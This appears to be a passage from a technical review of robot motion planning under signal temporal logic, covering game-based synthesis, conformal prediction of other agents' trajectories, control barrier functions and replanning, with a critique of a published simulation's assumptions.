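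Lindemann and colleagues offer uncontrollable propositions as a way to model people and other agents. These propositions represent momentary events, but people and vehicles move continuously, and a person may stand in a doorway for some time. The language can describe the doorway with two events, "door blocked" and "door clear", and use the past form of "until" to express that someone blocked the door and nobody has cleared it since. This does not help with a requirement such as "stay 2 metres away from the pedestrian", which depends on a position that keeps changing. The game also requires the robot to be ready for any permitted behaviour, even if no real person would behave that way.

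Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the other agent an STL task of its own in *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis*. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a plan and a follower responds to it. Here the robot is the leader. It knows the follower's formula $\phi^F$ and announces its entire sequence of inputs. The follower may respond with any inputs that satisfy $\phi^F$, or does nothing if there are none. The leader needs a plan that satisfies its own formula $\phi^L$ for every possible response.

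The leader can either let the follower succeed (a cooperative solution) or make the follower's task impossible (an antagonistic one). To find a cooperative solution, the algorithm starts with randomly chosen follower inputs and then collects counterexamples, as Raman and colleagues' method does. A counterexample here is a follower response that satisfies $\phi^F$ but violates $\phi^L$ or raises the cost. Any plan the algorithm returns is valid, but whether a cooperative plan is optimal depends on those initial inputs.

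In the first case study, the leader and follower steered the same vehicle. The leader could accelerate it by up to 3 along each axis, the follower by only 0.01. The cost function was almost exactly the leader's robustness with its sign reversed. The cooperative plan took 7.5 seconds to compute and had a robustness of about 0.36. The antagonistic plan took 0.7 seconds and reached about 1.0, so the leader did better by making the follower fail. In the second case study, two follower robots had to stay within one unit of the leader while carrying out their own tasks. The algorithm found a cooperative plan in 11.4 seconds, but the plan left almost no margin for the leader's task.

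This model is less pessimistic than a game against an opponent, but it assumes a lot about the follower. The leader has to know the follower's goal, and an antagonistic plan is safe only if a follower who cannot succeed does nothing, whereas a pedestrian who cannot cross in one place will probably try another. Both players also fix their plans at the start, so the leader cannot respond to anything unexpected. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to add feedback.

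### Conformal prediction

One can also learn from recordings how other agents move. Lindemann's later work relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts a region around a prediction so that the true value lies inside with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain the procedure. One takes $K$ recorded cases, the calibration data, and computes a score for each, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual position. For a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the bound $C$ is the $p$-th smallest score, where

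$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil .$$

The score $R^{(0)}$ of a new case then satisfies $P(R^{(0)} \le C) \ge 1-\delta$. With 500 recordings and $\delta = 0.15$, $C$ is the 426th smallest score. The guarantee holds because the new score is equally likely to take any of the $K+1$ places in the ranking. This requires the new case and the recordings to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent cases from the same distribution meet this condition. The bound is infinite with fewer than 6 recordings for $\delta = 0.15$, or fewer than 99 for $\delta = 0.01$.

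The probability is an average over both new cases and possible sets of calibration data, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a region that contains the true value less often than the stated probability.

The survey lists three reasons to favour the method: it is easy to understand and modify, needs no assumptions about the predictor or the form of the distribution, and is fast enough for real-time use. In the abstract of his 2024 seminar, Lindemann contrasts it with optimization techniques that he considers either conservative or not scalable.

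### Planning around predicted trajectories

*Signal temporal logic control synthesis among uncontrollable dynamic agents with conformal prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to STL. A neural network predicts the other agents' trajectories, and conformal prediction puts a ball around each predicted position. An optimizer then searches for a plan that satisfies the formula wherever the agents are within these balls.

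The balls must all contain the agents' true states jointly, so Yu and colleagues compute a single score per recording. They divide the prediction error for each agent and time step by the largest error for that agent and step in the training data, and take the maximum of these ratios. For one agent, 20 time steps and a permitted failure probability of $\delta = 0.15$, this needs at least 6 calibration recordings. Bounding each step separately and dividing $\delta$ among the steps would need 133.

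If the optimizer finds a plan at the start, the robot fulfils the whole task with probability at least $1-\delta$, whereas risk predicates bound the risk only at each moment. A closed-loop version replans at every step as new observations arrive. A new prediction could make the remaining task look impossible, so for each requirement the optimizer may use whichever earlier or current ball is easiest to satisfy. If the first optimization problem has a solution, all later ones do too with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the guarantee for the task stays the same.

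The two case studies use $\delta = 0.15$, with 500 recordings for training, 500 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. In one, a heater must keep a hall within 5°C of two meeting rooms for an hour, while people in those rooms set their own temperatures. In the other, a robot follows a second robot that it cannot control, avoids obstacles and stops in a target region. The "margin" rows show controllers that maximize robustness.

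| Controller | Solvable at start | Solvable throughout | Mean computing time | Mean robustness | Task fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater, open loop | 1,000 | – | 0.148 s | 0.15 | 95.5% |
| Heater, closed loop | 999 | 986 | 5.90 s | 0.07 | 98.7% |
| Heater, open loop, margin | 927 | – | 1.79 s | 2.92 | 100% |
| Heater, closed loop, margin | 923 | 890 | 147 s | 2.80 | 96.4% |
| Robot, open loop | 1,000 | – | 0.70 s | 0.065 | 100% |
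| Robot, closed loop | 1,000 | 1,000 | 14.8 s | 0.065 | 100% |

The last column counts only runs that were solvable at the start. All controllers did much better than the required 85 per cent, which suggests that the plans are cautious. For the heater, the closed-loop success rates match the share of runs in which the optimizer kept finding a plan. The claim of efficiency is better supported for the calibration than for the planning. Computing the scaling factors took 0.007 seconds, compared with 2.82 seconds for an earlier method. The planner, however, solves mixed-integer programs, and the closed-loop robot needed 14.8 seconds of computation for a 20-second task.

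The method works in discrete time and accepts only formulas with a finite horizon. It could not handle the running example as written, because the robot in that example must answer calls forever.

### When people react to the robot

Yu and colleagues also assume that the robot's behaviour does not affect how the other agents move. This is true in both case studies, where the heater does not warm the meeting rooms and the second robot ignores the first. They argue that the assumption is also reasonable for a cautious car, because it hardly changes what pedestrians do. But if a car becomes more cautious because of its calibration data, pedestrians may start to cross in front of it more often, and the old recordings would then no longer represent their behaviour. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because a change in the controller causes it.

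In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) change the plan in small steps. The car starts with a safety radius large enough to be safe, say 2 metres around the pedestrian's predicted path. It drives the same plan many times and records what pedestrians do. The method then uses conformal prediction to calculate a new radius from these recordings, and adds the greatest distance that the next change of plan could shift a pedestrian's path. This makes the next plan safe too, and the process repeats.

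This gives a safety guarantee for every round and uses a stricter bound to account for unlucky calibration data. With 500 recordings and a permitted failure rate of 15 per cent, 95 per cent confidence in the calibration requires using roughly the 90.5th percentile of the scores instead of the 85th. However, the engineer has to know a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car, which is hard to establish for real people. The car also adapts only between rounds, since it fixes its inputs before each one.

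*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses similar limits for teams of robots that share the calibration work. It also surveys related methods, some with weaker guarantees. With one, repeated recalibration is guaranteed only to converge eventually, and only if each round changes the behaviour less than the one before. Another bounds the share of wrong predictions only in the long run, so a robot could make many of its errors in the first few runs and still meet the guarantee.

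## Planning, replanning and controlling the robot

The winning set determines which regions the robot should be in and when, but not how it gets there. Lindemann and colleagues use a library of feedback controllers to move the robot. Each controller carries out one timed move, such as "stay outside R1, then be inside it at time τ". The planner uses only moves that some controller in the library can carry out.

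### Timed moves between regions

Planners for temporal logic usually divide the robot's surroundings into small cells, build an automaton with one state per cell, and combine it with the automaton of the specification. If the two automata have $m$ and $n$ states, the combined one has about $mn$, so 1,000 cells and 500 specification states give about 500,000 states.

*Efficient Automata-based Planning and Control under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2019) avoided this growth for tasks without events or risk. In its automaton for the robot, each state is a combination of predicates that already occurs in the specification's automaton, such as "outside R1 and R2 and clear of both obstacles". Each specification state therefore matches exactly one robot state, and the combined automaton has at most $n$ states. The 2021 method does the same with the tightened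 regions.

Each move between two such combinations has a range of permitted durations. The move is available if, for every duration $\tau$ in the range and every starting position in the first region, some controller achieves

$$G_{[0,\tau)}\,\mu_{inv} \;\wedge\; F_{\tau}\,\mu_{reach} \;\wedge\; G_{[0,\tau]}\,\mu_{ws}.$$

The robot must satisfy its current condition $\mu_{inv}$ until time $\tau$, satisfy the next condition $\mu_{reach}$ at $\tau$, and stay in the workspace $\mu_{ws}$ throughout. A second version covers leaving a region that includes its boundary, in which case the robot is still inside at $\tau$ and outside immediately afterwards.

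The algorithm deletes every event-free transition that no controller can carry out, and every first transition that does not fit the robot's starting position. It keeps the transitions that events force, because the robot does not choose when to make them. It also adds a clock that times the current move, so that the robot changes state only after a permitted duration.

A drawback of the small automaton is that a controller must work from every position in a region. In the running example, nearly all the free space is a single region, so the time allowed for reaching R1 must be long enough to get there from the farthest corner, even when the robot is right beside R1.

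### Control barrier functions

Lindemann and colleagues use time-varying control barrier functions for the moves in their simulation. A barrier function $b(x,t)$ assigns a number to each position and time, and an engineer constructs it so that the robot completes the move if $b$ never becomes negative. Suppose a robot 8 units from the centre $p$ of R1 has to be inside the tightened disc, of radius 0.39, at time 4. The engineer can choose $b(x,t) = r(t) - \lVert x - p \rVert$ and let the radius $r$ shrink from 8 to 0.39 over the four time units. The robot stays inside the shrinking disc as long as $b$ is nonnegative.

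In the 2020 conference paper, Lindemann and colleagues write the robot's motion as $\dot z = f(z) + g(z)u$ plus an unknown disturbance of size at most $C$. Here $z$ is the position and heading and $u$ the control input. The controller enforces

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial z}\big(f(z) + g(z)u\big) + \frac{\partial b}{\partial t} \;\ge\; -\alpha\, b + \Big\lVert \frac{\partial b}{\partial z} \Big\rVert C .$$

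The left side is the rate at which $b$ changes without the disturbance, and the last term covers the worst disturbance. The inequality therefore ensures that $b$ never falls faster than $\alpha b$. It can drop quickly while it is large, but it has to level off as it approaches 0. If $b$ starts at $b_0 \ge 0$, it is still at least $b_0 e^{-\alpha t}$ at time $t$. At each moment, the controller picks the smallest input that satisfies the inequality. Finding that input is a quadratic program with one linear constraint, which a computer can solve quickly.

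A unicycle, the standard model of a vehicle that can drive forwards and turn but cannot move sideways, may have no such input. If the goal lies directly to its side, neither driving nor turning brings it closer at that instant. The 2020 paper solves this by controlling a point $p$ that lies a short distance $l$ ahead of the vehicle. With forward speed $v$, turning rate $\omega$ and heading $\theta$, and ignoring drift, this point moves at

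$$\dot p = v\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta) + l\,\omega\,(-\sin\theta, \cos\theta).$$

Turning now moves the point sideways, so the controller can move it in any direction. To make the vehicle itself meet the requirement, the engineer tightens each predicate by a further margin $\chi$ and chooses $l \le \chi / L$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the predicate function changes with position. However, a small $l$ requires fast turning, since moving the point sideways at speed $w$ takes a turning rate of $w/l$. The quadratic program does not limit speed or turning rate.

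The 2020 theorem also requires predicate functions that are concave in the robot's position. The function for reaching a disc is concave, but the one for avoiding a round obstacle is not. If the goal lies straight behind such an obstacle, the pull of the goal and the push of the obstacle can cancel out, leaving no direction that increases $b$. The 2020 paper used obstacles with straight edges, and its planner chose the side on which to pass them by splitting the task into six successive moves. The 2021 paper has round obstacles and does not give the barrier functions it used for them, so the 2020 theorem does not establish that the library exists. Lindemann and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of controller open, and list funnel controllers, time-varying vector fields and optimization-based methods as alternatives.

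### Replanning after an event

The robot starts with a nominal plan that assumes no events will occur. A graph search finds a path through the automaton that stays in the winning set and visits accepting states infinitely often. The path has a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. The planner assigns a time to each transition and runs the corresponding controllers one after another.

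When an event occurs, the planner searches again from the current state. The first transition of the new path must fit the event and the robot's actual position, and for the rest of the path the planner again assumes no further events. The winning set guarantees that a path exists, but without the search to make the robot follow it, the robot could remain in winning states forever while postponing its task.

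The winning set from the satisfiability check is not sufficient here. The predecessor operation used to compute it requires only that some position satisfies the next transition, not that the robot is at that position. Suppose a robot is driving along a corridor towards a door at $x = 5$, and the only transition for a call requires $x \le -1$ when the call comes. The original game allows this transition because such positions exist. But if the call comes when the robot is at $x = 2$, the robot would have to move to $x \le -1$ instantaneously.

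Lindemann and colleagues therefore compute the winning set with a stricter predecessor $\hat\pi(W)$. It contains a state $q$ only if, for every event, there is a transition into $W$ whose conditions, and those of the state it leads to, hold at every position allowed in $q$. An event may then change what the robot has to do next, but not where it has to be at that instant. The call for help in the running example meets this restriction.

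The printed definition applies this condition even when no event occurs, which would stop the robot from planning a move into another region. The paper's explanation and the simulation both suggest that the condition should apply only to transitions forced by events, since the controllers handle the other transitions.

The final theorem makes the same assumptions as the satisfiability theorem, except that the initial state must be in the stricter winning set. It also assumes that the controllers work as specified and that replanning is instantaneous. A robot that plans and replans in this way then satisfies the tightened formula. Under the conditions of the earlier soundness theorem, it also satisfies the original risk formula.

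### The simulation

In simulation, a unicycle robot carries out the running example. A drift unknown to the controller pushes it towards the origin at up to 0.5 distance units per time unit along each axis. Lindemann and colleagues assume that every move can take any duration of at least one time unit, and try two values for the gap between calls.

With $\zeta = 5$, the initial state is in the winning set and the planner finds a nominal plan. The simulation then places a call at time 1, and the planner revises the plan:

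| Location | Nominal plan | Plan after a call at time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside both regions | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| In R1 | 4 to 5.7 | 2 to 3 |
| Outside both regions | from 5.7 on | 3 to 4 |
| In R2 | – | from 4 on |

The robot visits R1 earlier than planned and then answers the call. Afterwards it stays in R2, where it already satisfies any later call.

With $\zeta = 1$, the initial state is not in the winning set, so the planner finds no plan. Lindemann and colleagues explain that calls could come so often that the robot would always have to be in R2, with no time for R1. But the formula requires only that, after a recent call, the robot be less than three time units away from a visit to R2. If moves can take one time unit, as the simulation assumes, the robot can satisfy the formula under any pattern of calls by following a fixed route: it reaches R1 at time 1, leaves at 2, reaches R2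 at 3 and stays there. The task is therefore achievable with $\zeta = 1$, but the method does not find this solution.

The reason may be that each call restarts the clock that times the robot's moves. The paper does not specify whether it does. Calls one time unit apart can then interrupt every move before its minimum duration has passed, so the robot never leaves its first region. With $\zeta = 5$, the robot has time for several moves between calls, so a restarted clock would explain both results.

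### How fast the robot must drive

The revised plan leaves no spare time. The robot reaches R1 one time unit after the call, stays there for one time unit and takes one more to cross to R2, arriving at time 4, the latest the formula permits. The nearest edges of the two tightened regions are 6.4 distance units apart, but the tightened obstacles block the straight path. The shortest way round, calculated from the published positions, is about 7.6 units long. If the units were metres and seconds, the robot would have to average 27 kilometres per hour on this crossing, and the bend around the obstacle would subject it to about five times the acceleration of gravity at that speed.

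In a slower plan, the robot could visit R2 from time 2 to 3 and reach R1 just before time 5, which leaves almost two time units for the crossing. Nothing in the search favors this order, because the automaton contains durations but no distances.

No method can guarantee the task for a robot slower than about 2.5 distance units per time unit, because a call may come just as the robot enters R1, leaving it three time units to reach R2. The framework could account for a robot's speed limits, since each move can have its own range of durations. An engineer could enter realistic minimum times and run the game again. The published simulation uses a minimum of one time unit for every move, so its positive result is weak evidence about how a robot with a real motor would perform.

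### Computing time and missed solutions

Lindemann and colleagues ran their unoptimized MATLAB code on a 1.4 GHz quad-core Intel Core i5 with 8 GB of memory. Building the specification's automaton took 2.5 seconds, dividing it into clock regions took 78.5, computing the winning set took 130, and the graph search took 15.5. Together these steps took almost four minutes for a task with four regions and one type of event.

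Larger tasks could take much longer, because the automaton can grow exponentially with the formula. Lindemann and colleagues reply that the expensive steps can run before the robot starts, and that deleting impossible states and transitions makes the automaton considerably smaller. They add that the size of this reduction depends on how the predicates overlap, so it can't be stated in general.

The method runs the search after a call online, while the robot is moving. The paper does not report the time for this search separately. If it took close to 15.5 seconds and a time unit were one second, the robot would miss its three-second deadline before it had a new plan. Since the automaton is finite, an engineer could compute a response for every winning state in advance, but this would take more memory.

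The method is sound under its assumptions but not complete. Lindemann and colleagues attribute the incompleteness to the tightened regions, the enforced delay between transitions, and controllers that may fail to make a move that is physically possible. They regard the last as inherent in nonlinear control rather than as a drawback of their method. The method can also miss solutions because it requires moves and responses to events to work from every position in a region, although the robot is at only one of them at a time.

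Lindemann and colleagues demonstrate the full method only in this one simulated scenario, with one map and one call. They report no tests with random object positions, no comparison with another planner and no trial on a physical robot.
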